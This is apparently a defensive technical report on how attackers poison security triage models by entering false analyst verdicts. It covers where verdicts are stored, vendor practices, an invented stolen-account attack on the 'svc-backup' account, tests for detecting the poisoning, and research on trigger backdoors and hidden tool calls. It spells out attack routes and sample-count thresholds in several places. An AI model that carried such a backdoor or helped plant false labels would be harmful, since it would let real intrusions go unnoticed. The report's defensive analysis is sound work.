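# Poisoned analyst feedback in a customer's fine-tuned security model: finding it and removing it

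## How an analyst's verdict can end up in a model's weights

Poisoned analyst feedback is a form of data poisoning, an attack on the data that an AI model learns from. Analysts record whether each security alert was a real attack, and some products that sort alerts learn from those records. An attacker who adds false records can teach such a product to dismiss a real attack. If the product keeps each record as a written note, someone can search for the false notes and delete them. But training a model on the records spreads their effect across its weights, which are millions of numbers, and there may be no single entry to delete.

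### Alerts, verdicts and triage models

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Monitoring software raises an alert when it finds something suspicious, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a program that reads stored passwords. The alert records what happened and when, which rule triggered it, and which accounts and machines were involved. Many organisations hire an outside SOC. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes one at the security company Sophos that handles alerts for many customers. Each customer's separate space in such a shared service is called a tenant.

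An analyst opens an alert, examines its context and records a verdict of malicious or benign. Most alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Each alert takes around an hour to investigate, according to *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026). Ndichu and colleagues report that under this load, analysts start to skim alerts or write rules that silence whole classes of them.

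A triage model takes over part of this job by deciding whether an alert is closed or goes to an analyst. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), for instance, the model receives the alert, the last 25 events behind it and some context, such as a person's role and usual working hours. An answer of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert (0.9 in a stricter set-up). Wrongly closing an alert is much worse than wrongly leaving one open. A harmless alert that stays open wastes an analyst's time, but a closed alert may get no further human review, according to the deciding model's instructions in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

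Vendors want these models to learn from local verdicts because the right answer often depends on the company. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) notes that a general model lacks information about which machines matter most to the company, how its business runs and how much risk it accepts. In a test on real alerts about theft of Windows credentials, the model got 22% of 100 alerts right without local guidance, because it passed nearly everything to the analysts. With guidance drawn from the company's own verdicts, it got 91% right and missed no attack. On later alerts the guided model still missed no attack, but its accuracy fell to 54%, no better than the unguided model's on those alerts. Most of the harmless alerts now came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier records. So a vendor that learns from local verdicts has to keep learning from them, and each new round can bring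 in false ones.

### One verdict, kept in three ways

In an invented example, an alert shows the account "svc-backup" reading 40,000 files from a finance server at two in the morning and copying them to another machine. This looks like theft, but it could also be a backup. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* lists nightly backups in its model's standing instructions as legitimate activity that looks suspicious. An analyst checks the schedule and records "benign, this is our backup job". The verdict is correct, and the product determines what happens to it next.

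The verdict may become a memory entry, a stored note that an AI agent reads at run time. When "svc-backup" next sets off an alert, the software gives the model the note along with the alert. The model itself does not change. Microsoft documents such a memory for its Security Copilot agents, with a screen where an administrator can view, edit and delete the contents. If the administrator deletes the note, the next run goes ahead without it. A single verdict is harder to isolate when software condenses many of them into one text. Chen and colleagues turn 100 labelled alerts into a guide of a few thousand words or word-pieces, which operators can read and revise. But the "svc-backup" verdict may appear there only as half a sentence about scheduled jobs, and there may be no line that corresponds to it alone.

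Or the verdict may become part of a statistic. In the Sophos system, software computes for each new alert what share of recent alerts on the same account analysts marked malicious:

$$f = \frac{\text{alerts on this account marked malicious in the window}}{\text{all alerts on this account that analysts resolved in the window}}$$

The windows run back one, seven and thirty days. Suppose analysts have resolved nine alerts on "svc-backup" in the past thirty days and marked one malicious. The new verdict moves the share from one in nine to one in ten. A classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, uses this figure along with others, including the same kind of share for each type of alert. The classifier learned from old verdicts how much an account's recent record counts in general, but the name "svc-backup" never enters its weights. Turcotte and colleagues chose this design to avoid frequent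 retraining, and in six months of live use it closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts. As a side effect, the new verdict drops out of the longest window after thirty days, and its direct influence ends without anyone having to remove it.

The last possibility is that the verdict goes into the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its answers. The vendor pairs the text of the alert with the label "benign", adds the pair to a training set and trains the model further. Doing this with one customer's data, for that customer's use only, is called tenant-specific fine-tuning. In the simplest version, the training pair holds only the alert and the label, without the reason given in the memory note, which was the backup job. The model may therefore link "benign" to the account, the hour, the server or the number of files. An attacker who wants one account to pass unnoticed would want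 the model to link the label to that account.

### What training does with the verdict

Fine-tuning starts from a model that a developer has already trained on general text. In supervised fine-tuning, each example comes with the answer that the model ought to give. A formula called the loss measures how far the model is from giving it:

$$L = -\log p(\text{benign} \mid \text{alert})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. If that label is "benign" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.9 it is 0.11. For each trainable weight, the training software calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over all the examples, usually several times. A verdict that contradicts the model's current prediction changes the weights more than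 one that confirms it, whether or not the verdict is true.

Developers of general language models apply this loss to every word of an answer. For triage, a developer can apply it only to the label, as Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) did in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*. Khanna and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike trained a model to write out its reasoning before the label. They used 388,336 alerts with human labels and reached 82.6% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for the best general model they tried, Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded.

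Where the security model got an alert wrong, the researchers gave a language model the recorded label and had it write an argument for that label. They kept only the arguments that read like independent analysis and trained the security model on those. If an analyst had falsely labeled an attack harmless, this step would produce a persuasive argument for that label and train the model on it. This is an inference from the method, not something the researchers measured. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model only when its label matched the human one, so the verdicts shaped the weights a second time.

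Changing every weight for every customer would be expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the usual way round this. A language model consists largely of matrices, tables of numbers that multiply whatever passes through them. Their method leaves each original matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, where $r$, called the rank, is small. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the correction does nothing at first. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Together, these pairs of matrices make up the adapter.

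An original matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Hu and colleagues added such pairs only to the part of the model called attention. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes adding them to every linear layer, which can bring the whole adapter to millions of numbers, still few compared with the model. For GPT-3, whose weights took up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues got an adapter of 35 megabytes. With adapters, a hundred customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

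That is a strong reason for a vendor with hundreds of tenants to use adapters, which also limit the harm from false verdicts. If the false verdicts reach only one customer's adapter, the base model and the other customers' adapters are unaffected, and subtracting $BA$ restores $W_0$ exactly. But this also removes everything the model learned from that customer's analysts, including what it learned from true verdicts.

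### Why no single number holds a single verdict

A company with 15,000 verdicts has more than eight adapter numbers per verdict in that one matrix alone. One might hope that each verdict gets a few numbers of its own. Training does not share them out like that. Let $x$ be the list of numbers that reaches the matrix when the model processes one alert, and let $\delta$ record how the loss would change with each number that comes out. Leaving aside a constant, the adjustments that the verdict calls for are proportional to

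$$\delta\,(Ax)^{\top} \text{ for } B \qquad\text{and}\qquad B^{\top}\delta\,x^{\top} \text{ for } A.$$

Each of these is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a full table of numbers. One verdict therefore shifts practically all 131,072 numbers slightly, and the next verdict shifts the same numbers again. The first step changes only $B$, because $B$ is still zero. By the end, each number is the total of many thousands of shifts. Even a vendor that had logged every shift could not simply subtract one verdict's share, because without that verdict all the later shifts would have been different. A single number also means little by itself, because doubling everything in $B$ and halving everything in $A$ leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

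Lemley and Cooper (2026) make the same point for lawyers in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. One can point to the ones and zeros that make up a file on a disk, but generally cannot do the same for a piece of information in a model. Lemley and Cooper stress that developers are not hiding its location; they typically do not know it.

Traces that are spread through a model can still be found. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that language models had memorised. The traces ran through the whole model but were strongest in certain regions, mostly the lower layers. When the researchers took a model with one billion weights and set the most influential 0.002% of its internal weights to zero, it could no longer recite the passages in their sample, and its performance on other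 text barely changed. Those were still more than ten thousand weights, which together served dozens of passages. The researchers also had the passages in hand and could use saved copies of the model from many points in its training. Someone who suspects false verdicts but does not know which ones they are has much less to work with. A memorised passage also differs from a wrong label, and Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to training on faulty labels.

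### How false verdicts get in, and an invented case

A false verdict is a wrong verdict that an attacker enters or causes so that a system will learn from it. The attacker may log in with an analyst's stolen account. The attacker may also be an insider; *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a malicious annotator as a source of flipped labels. Or the attacker may deceive an honest analyst, for example by copying files during the backup window with a tool named after the backup program. None of these routes requires access to the model or to the vendor's training software. The alert can stay exactly as the monitoring system recorded it, with only the label wrong. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes this variant in its classification of attacks.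 Designers do not always plan for it. Chen and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the labels.

Suppose the company with the backup job records 5,000 verdicts a quarter. At the end of each quarter, its vendor trains an adapter for it on all verdicts to date. On 10 May, an attacker with a stolen analyst account begins marking alerts on the account "svc-backup" as benign, though they are signs of a real intrusion. The attacker reuses the comment about a backup job that the honest analyst once wrote. These false verdicts teach the model to clear alerts on "svc-backup", the target. By 20 August there are 120 of them, 60 from before the June training and 60 from after it.

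| Version | Trained at the end of | Verdicts in training data | False verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | June | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 3 | September | 15,000 | 120 | 0.8% |

The company discovers the 120 false verdicts on 15 November. Version 3 of the model is already in service, trained on a set in which one verdict in 125 is false. The next training is due at the end of December, on records that still contain all 120. If the product had kept only thirty-day counts, the last false verdict would have dropped out of them in September, and if it had kept notes, the company could have deleted the 120 false ones.

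## Finding out whether a product trains on your analysts' feedback

The company in the invented case needs to know where its product stores an analyst's verdict, because that determines whether deleting 120 records would be enough. The vendor's documentation may not make this clear, because vendors use "learn", "train" and "fine-tune" for very different things. ReliaQuest, which runs security operations for other companies, has a guide called *Train Your Own AI Model for SecOps*, but the guide describes carefully written instructions, searches of past incidents and a form for analysts' comments. *Real Time Feedback* (Tevet, 2024) uses "fine-tuning" for what happens after a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down in the product of Intezer, the security company Tevet runs. Radiant Security writes that each correction updates "feature weights" and, further down the same page, that "base model weights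 remain stable".

Some vendors say more plainly whether they train on customer data. Trellix says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not use customer data to train models and that its models "do not mutate or train themselves from your data". Anthropic's customer story, *Trellix deploys autonomous security agents with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, attributes this to a design choice to have Trellix's agents consult documentation instead of fine-tuning them. Trend Micro gives a similar assurance about its assistant, Companion. Torq (2026) announced the opposite, a private model for every customer that trains on that customer's verdicts.

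Splunk says in *Opt in or out of AI training and fine-turning* that it does not train on feedback by default, but in *Feature Overview* that it might unless the customer opts out. A Splunk customer would have to check the setting and get Splunk's answer in writing.

Palo Alto Networks' *Create a Machine Learning Model* explains how customers can train a classifier on their own past incidents. CrowdStrike trains its models on its own analysts' decisions. Elastic has published how its internal security team's triage system works. Intezer has since released Org Brain, which Tevet (2026) calls "a memory system" in *Loop engineering comes to the SOC*.

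| Where the feedback goes | Product | What the company describes |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the model reads | Security Alert Triage Agent | Microsoft: a list of lessons that an administrator can reject |
| Text that the model reads | Elastic's internal system | Elastic: analysts' reasons for closing cases in the last 30 days |
| Text that the model reads | Intezer Org Brain | Tevet: conclusions that a second AI model writes after each investigation |
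| Running counts and a classifier | Sophos AACT | Turcotte and colleagues: shares of recent alerts that analysts marked malicious |
| Weights, for one customer | Torq Reflex | Torq: a model for each customer, trained on confirmed verdicts |
| Weights, for one customer | Cortex XSOAR phishing classifier | Palo Alto Networks: a model that the customer trains on its own incidents |
| Weights, shared | Charlotte AI | CrowdStrike: models trained on CrowdStrike analysts' decisions |
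| Possibly shared weights | Splunk's AI assistant | Splunk: two conflicting defaults |
| Unclear | Radiant | Radiant Security: stable base weights and changing "contextual parameters" |
| Probably text | GreyMatter | ReliaQuest: prompts, searches and a feedback form |
| No training on customer data | Trellix Wise, Trend Micro Companion | Trellix and Trend Micro: a plain denial |

Every row is based on a company's description of its own product, and the software may behave differently.

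### Lessons, past cases and rewritten notes

Microsoft's agent, formerly called Phishing Triage Agent, has the most detailed public documentation of the group. An analyst who disagrees with the agent changes its classification and writes a reason. By default the reason goes only into an audit list. If the analyst ticks "Use this feedback to teach the agent", the software rewrites the reason as a general lesson and can show the analyst the result before saving it. It also checks for conflicts with earlier feedback. Microsoft had warned in an older set of answers about its agents that users would see neither the agent's interpretation nor any conflict.

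The agent takes feedback only on email and collaboration alerts, although it also triages some cloud and identity alerts. The attacker in the invented case, who wants the model to ignore "svc-backup", could not achieve that through this agent's feedback form. An attacker who wants phishing emails from a particular sender to pass would have a better chance.

For each piece of feedback, Microsoft lists who gave it and when, the alert, the original text, the lesson and whether the agent is using it. Someone with the Security Administrator role can reject it, and the agent then stops using it. Each piece must be rejected separately, so 120 false lessons would take 120 rejections. Removing the agent deletes all the feedback at once, but the feedback is the best evidence of what the attacker did, so an investigator should copy the list first.

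The conflict check is a limited defence because it only compares feedback with other feedback and can't tell which is correct. If an attacker writes the first lesson about a sender, the warning appears only when an honest analyst later writes the opposite. That warning can still expose the attack, since Microsoft directs the analyst to the earlier entry and suggests either rejecting it or rewriting the new one. But a tired analyst may rewrite the new one and leave the attacker's entry in place.

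Other Security Copilot agents treat feedback differently. Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* describes a feedback button with a menu that lets the user send feedback to either the agent or Microsoft. For an agent that sorts alerts about risky insiders, Microsoft's *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025) stated that feedback would go straight to Microsoft and not into the agent's memory. That notice expired in March 2026, and the arrangement may have changed. Microsoft also trains models on a single customer's data in an office product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning. A customer therefore has to ask whether a particular agent's feedback is used for training, rather than ask about Security Copilot as a whole.

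When a detection rule raises an alert in Elastic's system, a fixed query fetches the cases that analysts closed on the same rule in the past 30 days, with the analysts' chosen reasons and comments. The system has no separate store of lessons. One AI agent looks for patterns in the cases, a second investigates and a third writes a summary. The first agent is told that the analyst's chosen result "should be seen as the truth". If a rule has fired 50 times and analysts called 48 of the alerts false alarms, the agents receive this history before they decide.

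Elastic reports that the share of correct AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92% without a change of model. The gain cannot all come from past verdicts, because the team also gave the agents each rule's investigation guide and data about employees, such as who had recently joined or was about to leave. Elastic counts a verdict as correct if it matches the reason the analyst gave for closing the case. Analysts can now close a case and mark the AI as correct with one click, so some of the agreement may come from analysts accepting the AI verdict they have just read.

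That button can also prolong the effect of a false verdict, which in principle drops out of the search after 30 days. Suppose the false verdicts lead the agents to call the next alert on "svc-backup" benign, and a busy analyst clicks to agree. The system now has a new benign verdict that will influence its answers for another 30 days. Honest analysts could keep renewing the error in this way even after the attacker stopped entering false verdicts. Elastic does not report this happening, but it follows from the design.

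Intezer's memory raises another difficulty, because deleting a false verdict may not delete what the system concluded from it. In 2024 Tevet described feedback as leading to rules and exceptions for the customer's environment and "potentially adjusting our core analysis algorithms", which is too vague to show whether feedback changes a model's weights. Tevet is clearer about the 2026 product. After an investigation, a stronger AI model reviews what happened, including any correction by an analyst, and writes its conclusions into the memory. Intezer can also load years of old cases before the first new alert arrives. None of this requires changing weights. But a false verdict may survive as a general conclusion that no longer mentions the case it came from, and an administrator would have to find that conclusion by reading the memory, which is tedious but much easier than reading weights.

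### Counts that expire, and a classifier that does not

Sophos's AACT uses numbers where the others use text. It tracks the shares of malicious verdicts and how often analysts recently opened an investigation. Its classifier turns these figures and a few others into a score, and software closes the alerts that score low enough. The classifier is a gradient-boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. New verdicts enter the counts within five minutes.

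AACT closed 61% of alerts. To check how many real attacks it was closing, Turcotte and colleagues sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, drawn evenly from the different types. They estimated that it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one a week per customer. Usually another alert from the same incident still reached analysts. In two cases none did, both because of a wrong label from an analyst.

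The system is known to have missed only two incidents altogether, both because of honest mistakes in the labels. Turcotte and colleagues nevertheless rate the risk from sophisticated attackers as low. They argue that an attacker would have to keep imitating harmless activity well enough to fool the analysts, and would more likely try to avoid raising an alert at all. This is reasonable for an attacker outside the organisation, but it does not cover a stolen analyst account, which would let an attacker enter false labels without fooling anyone. Turcotte and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to a judgment that several analysts have made than to one from a single analyst, which would help in both situations.

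AACT fits only partly in the middle of the table. The counts expire after 30 days, but Sophos also retrains the classifier from time to time on old labeled alerts. A false verdict still uncorrected at that point becomes a training example. It may slightly change how much weight the classifier gives to any account's recent record, and because all customers share the classifier, the change would affect all of them. Some of the counts also cover all customers. For Sophos's customers, the practical danger is still mostly in the counts, where the target's own record has a direct effect.

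### Weights trained for one customer

Torq Reflex is the clearest case of tenant-specific fine-tuning among these products. In MSSP Alert's *Torq SOC Brain trains on analyst decisions to improve AI SOC accuracy*, Torq's chief technology officer, Leonid Belkind, describes it as an encoder with a classifier head. The encoder is a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, and the head is a small network that turns those numbers into a verdict. Torq trains a separate model for each customer. It does not say whether training changes the whole encoder, an adapter or only the head, which would affect how to repair the model.

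In *Torq Reflex*, Cohen, who heads AI at Torq, explains why the company trains on analysts' corrections. The paper reports on more than 1,000 corrections by analysts at four customers. In about half, the AI had lacked some fact, such as an administrator's authority to do what the alert showed. In the rest, it had the same facts as the analyst but came to a different conclusion. Extra notes can supply a missing fact, but Cohen argues that they cannot make a model weigh evidence as a particular team does. On alerts where the AI had been wrong and a person had stepped in, the trained model matched the analyst's verdict 92% of the time, compared with 78% for a method that looked up similar past corrections.

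Those figures support training over look-ups, at least for Torq's customers and in Torq's own comparison. Like Elastic's figure, they measure agreement with recorded verdicts, so a model that reproduces false verdicts scores higher than one that doesn't. A customer who watches only this agreement could see it improve while an attack on the feedback is succeeding.

According to Cohen, every analyst decision retrains the model, which becomes useful after about two weeks of normal work. MSSP Alert quotes Belkind as saying that some customers saw a dramatic gain after a few dozen verdicts. If so, a few dozen false verdicts about a single account might change the model as much, although Torq has published no test of this.

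The product has two safeguards, neither of which Torq designed for false verdicts. One is the confidence score. When Reflex is confident, its verdict can close an alert or even start a response. Otherwise, a general language model analyses the alert and an analyst decides. This helps when the model is unsure, but training on false verdicts makes it confident about the target, so the alert skips the analysis and human review that might have caught the error.

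The other safeguard is a loss that treats missing an attack as worse than raising a false alarm. Belkind calls it weighted cross-entropy, and in its usual form it multiplies the loss from the previous section by a number that depends on the recorded verdict $y$:

$$L = -w_y \log p(y \mid \text{alert})$$

Suppose that a malicious verdict counts $w$ times as much as a benign one. If the model cannot tell a group of alerts apart, and analysts marked $n_m$ of them malicious and $n_b$ benign, the loss is lowest when the model gives

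$$p(\text{malicious}) = \frac{w\,n_m}{w\,n_m + n_b}.$$

With 10 true malicious verdicts against 120 false benign ones, the probability is 7.7% if both kinds count equally. If a malicious verdict counts five times as much, the probability is 29%, which might be enough to send the alert to an analyst. The five is invented because Torq has not published its weights. But with no malicious verdicts in the group, the probability is zero whatever $w$ is. The attacker therefore does best by choosing an account or a kind of alert that nobody has marked malicious before.

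Besides Reflex, Torq offers Recall, which searches old cases for the same file, address or machine, and Retrospect, which imports cases from the customer's previous tool. A false verdict can therefore be both a precedent in Recall and a training example in Reflex, and removing it from Recall's search would not remove its effect on Reflex's weights. Switching vendors would not help if the customer brought the old cases along. MSSP Alert points out that imported history can contain inconsistent verdicts and outdated policies. It can also contain false verdicts.

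Palo Alto Networks has offered a simpler form of customer training for years. Its Cortex XSOAR software lets a customer train a classifier on its own incidents, mainly phishing emails. The customer chooses two or three verdicts and needs at least 50 incidents for each. The company's *DBot Create Phishing Classifier V2 Job* suggests running the training repeatedly, for example every week. The model can then close incidents automatically, as its *Use the Phishing Classifier in Production* explains. Those instructions are for a version the company has retired, but its *DBotBuildPhishingClassifier* lists the training script for the newer Cortex XSIAM as well.

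Cortex customers train the model themselves and can write a query to select the incidents used for training. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of excluding incidents that the classifier closed, so that it does not learn from its own answers. The same query could exclude one analyst's verdicts if the customer discovers that the analyst's account was stolen. Torq does not describe such a control in its announcements.

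Radiant Security may belong in this group. It says that base weights stay stable while "contextual parameters" change. That could describe an adapter, a small classifier on top of a fixed model, or, if the parameters are stored notes, no training at all. On another page, Radiant rules out using customer data to train shared models, so any changes presumably apply to only one customer. A customer could find out which of these Radiant uses by asking which file changes when an analyst corrects a verdict.

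### Weights that every customer shares

CrowdStrike sells a service in which its own analysts handle customers' alerts, and it says that every triage decision they make "informs and trains" the models behind its AI agents. The 98% accuracy it reports for Charlotte AI is, again, agreement with those analysts. A customer's own staff do not appear in this loop, so an attacker who stole one of their accounts could not use it to poison the models and would have to deceive a CrowdStrike analyst instead. A handful of false verdicts would then be mixed with decisions on many other organisations' alerts, which should weaken their effect, but no single customer could have them removed.

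The company has also promised something closer to tenant-specific fine-tuning. In October 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) announced that customers "will be able to fine-tune" Nemotron, a family of open models from NVIDIA, for their own agents. It warned that some of the features might not yet be available. At CrowdStrike's 2026 conference the two companies presented SafeMind, a system that runs inside CrowdStrike's platform. NVIDIA (2026) describes SafeMind's defensive model as a Nemotron model that CrowdStrike trained further on its own data. Customers can connect their own models to the surrounding software, but NVIDIA does not mention a service that trains a model on a customer's verdicts. On this account, the training that has shipped is done by the vendor. A customer that brings its own fine-tuned model has done that training itself and should have the records.

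### How common is it?

When it launched Reflex, Torq claimed that nearly all rival products merely retrieve old cases and pass them to a language model. Torq has an obvious interest in saying so, but the rivals' own descriptions mostly support it. Of the twelve companies in the table, two document training for a single customer, and one of these does it mainly for phishing emails. Radiant might be a third. The table overrepresents companies that advertise learning, so the proportion across the whole market is probably lower.

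Tenant-specific fine-tuning therefore exists but is uncommon, and it is much rarer than the words "train" and "fine-tune" are in marketing, because companies that sell on learning have a reason to use them. A vendor that doesn't mention training may still do it, since companies that sell on privacy have a reason to avoid the word. Practical details are a better guide than the headline. A minimum number of examples, a retraining schedule or a delay of days before feedback takes effect suggests that feedback changes the model's weights. A list of lessons that take effect on the next alert suggests that the product stores feedback in memory.

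### The switch-off test

A customer can also test the product directly by giving it one harmless piece of feedback, confirming that its answers change, then withdrawing the feedback and checking whether the old answers come back.

With Microsoft's agent, the company could send itself 20 nearly identical, ordinary emails from a new test domain and report each as phishing, which starts the agent. One email isn't enough because a language model may answer differently when it sees the same thing twice. Suppose the agent closes 1 of the 20. An analyst then teaches it that mail from this domain is legitimate, and it closes 19 of the next 20. After an administrator rejects the lesson, the company reports 20 more emails, each of which starts a fresh session, and the agent closes 2.

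If the lesson still influenced the agent enough to make it close half of such emails, a result of 2 or fewer would occur about once in 5,000 attempts, assuming the runs are independent. The company can conclude that the lesson acted mainly through the memory and that rejecting it worked. It should also report some emails from a second domain that nobody gives feedback on. Cohen notes that a product's behavior can shift when the provider upgrades the underlying language model, and the second set would reveal this.

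The timing of the effect is informative as well:

| Where the verdict is | When the effect begins | After someone withdraws the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | At the next alert | It ends at the next alert |
| Search of past cases | At the next alert | It lasts until someone corrects the case or the case becomes too old |
| Running counts | Within minutes | It lasts until someone corrects the verdict or the window passes |
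| Weights | After the next training | It lasts until the vendor retrains or replaces the model |

If the effect persists, the model's weights are only one possible cause. In Elastic's design, the agents read the closed case, so withdrawing a comment elsewhere would change nothing while the case was still marked "benign". In Intezer's, a second model may already have turned the feedback into a general conclusion. Another analyst may also have given similar feedback. Before attributing the effect to the weights, the tester has to correct the case, wait for the windows to pass and, if possible, repeat the test with an empty memory. Emptying the memory in Microsoft's product requires removing the agent and setting it up again.

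If the effect disappears, the memory caused most of it, but the product may still train. One verdict among 15,000 might change the weights too little to notice in 20 runs. A stronger test uses a batch, say 50 benign verdicts on alerts about an invented account. If the model begins to clear that account only after a training date, and continues after all 50 verdicts are deleted from every list, count and case, a change in the weights is the most likely explanation. Because this test poisons the customer's own model, it belongs in a separate test tenant with automatic closing turned off, and the 50 verdicts must not stay in any records that the vendor trains on.

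A clean result applies only to the day of the test, because verdicts that have not reached the weights may still be in the records for the next training. Suppose the product in the invented case kept notes as well as training an adapter. On 16 November the company could delete a false note, see its effect disappear and believe the problem was solved, but the training at the end of December would still use all 120 false verdicts.

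## What a batch of false verdicts does to the model

By November, the company has trained two versions of its model on the attacker's verdicts, with 60 in one and 120 in the next. Whether that is enough to hide an attack depends on how models learn from a few wrong labels among many right ones. The closest published experiment was small and used synthetic alerts.

### One user's alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen wrote 1,000 short alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each had a user's name, a label and a line of text, such as a report that a password-stealing program had run. They then wrote 200 more malicious alerts, all about a user called Alice and falsely labeled benign. They added half of these to the training data and kept the other half for testing. About one label in eleven in the combined set was false. They trained two open models on this set, Llama 3.1 8B (eight billion weights) and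 Qwen3 4B (four billion).

| Training | Llama: overall accuracy | Llama: Alice's attacks called benign | Qwen: overall accuracy | Qwen: Alice's attacks called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Correct labels only | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| With the false labels | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look much better than the untrained one while dismissing every attack that involves one user, in this case Alice. Their poisoned models did dismiss Alice's alerts, but they may have dismissed everyone else's too. Both scored exactly 82.7% on the general test, while the untrained Qwen scored 17.3% and never labelled one of Alice's alerts benign. If the untrained model labelled every alert malicious, then 17.3% of the general test alerts were malicious, and a model that labelled every alert benign would score 82.7%.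 It would not be very surprising if the poisoned models did this, since 100 of the 250 malicious alerts in the combined set were labelled "benign". Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how these models classified attacks involving other users, which would show whether they dismissed only Alice's alerts.

By the same arithmetic, if all the errors of the correctly trained models were missed attacks, Llama missed about 23% of attacks overall and Qwen about 81%. Those rates are close to the 20% and 71% for Alice, so the models probably had no special difficulty with her and were just poor at spotting attacks, Qwen especially.

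Models trained on correct labels also miss attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, after one pass through a set of correct labels, a Qwen model of the same size closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen in training. After a second pass, it closed 13%. One account's wrongful closure rate, the share of truly malicious alerts that a triage model closes as benign, therefore means little unless compared with the rate for a model trained on clean data.

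The experiment has other limits. All the alerts had the same simple structure, while real alerts vary widely and contain far more evidence. Karlsen and Eilertsen were considering a security team that downloads a poisoned model, so they did not simulate analysts' feedback. They tried only one proportion of false labels and did not try to remove their effect.

### Number against share

The company in the invented case has about as many false verdicts as Karlsen and Eilertsen used, but they make up only 0.8% of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives vendors good reason not to be reassured by that low percentage.

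Researchers planted backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless three odd Latin words followed the request. They mixed different numbers of poisoned examples into training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. In another experiment, they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after the same kind of trigger. It did so more than 80% of the time once the training set held between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are less than 0.1% of the largest set.

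Size was not quite irrelevant. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their results and found that, for a given success rate, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly like

$$\log \log n,$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set. With natural logarithms, this quantity goes from 1.93 at 1,000 examples to 2.44 at 100,000. So a hundred times as much data calls for only about a quarter more poison.

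The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, mattered much more. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through training, and mostly failed when it came at the very beginning. At the end, it took about 100 examples to work, and it failed if the learning rate had shrunk to almost nothing by then. A customer normally wouldn't know any of these settings.

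A trigger phrase such as three odd Latin words is unlikely to appear by accident, so no clean example in these experiments contradicted the poisoned ones. But "svc-backup" is a working account with a history of honest verdicts. Any true malicious verdicts on it counteract the false ones, so the share of false verdicts does matter here. If the model cannot tell the real attacks on the account apart from those that the attacker marked benign, and both kinds of verdict count equally, it takes 52 true malicious verdicts against the 120 false ones to bring the probability of "benign" below 70%, the threshold some triage models use for closing alerts. True benign verdicts on the nightly backups help the attacker, because they also link the name with "benign".

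So the effect of the false verdicts probably depends on their share among alerts resembling the target's, and the other 14,000 or so verdicts offer little protection. This follows from how the loss works and fits what Souly and colleagues found, but they did not test it.

The number needed also depends on the behavior, so 50 to 90 is not a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 training runs meant to teach a small Qwen agent to make a hidden call to a software tool when it met a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when the 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

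### False ratings from an ordinary user

An attacker may not need an analyst's account if the product learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) studied a user who can only write to a model and rate its answers. The user gets the model to give a true or false answer at random, then upvotes the false one. The researchers mixed 200 poisoned ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on them. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had set up the exchange. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the poisoning.

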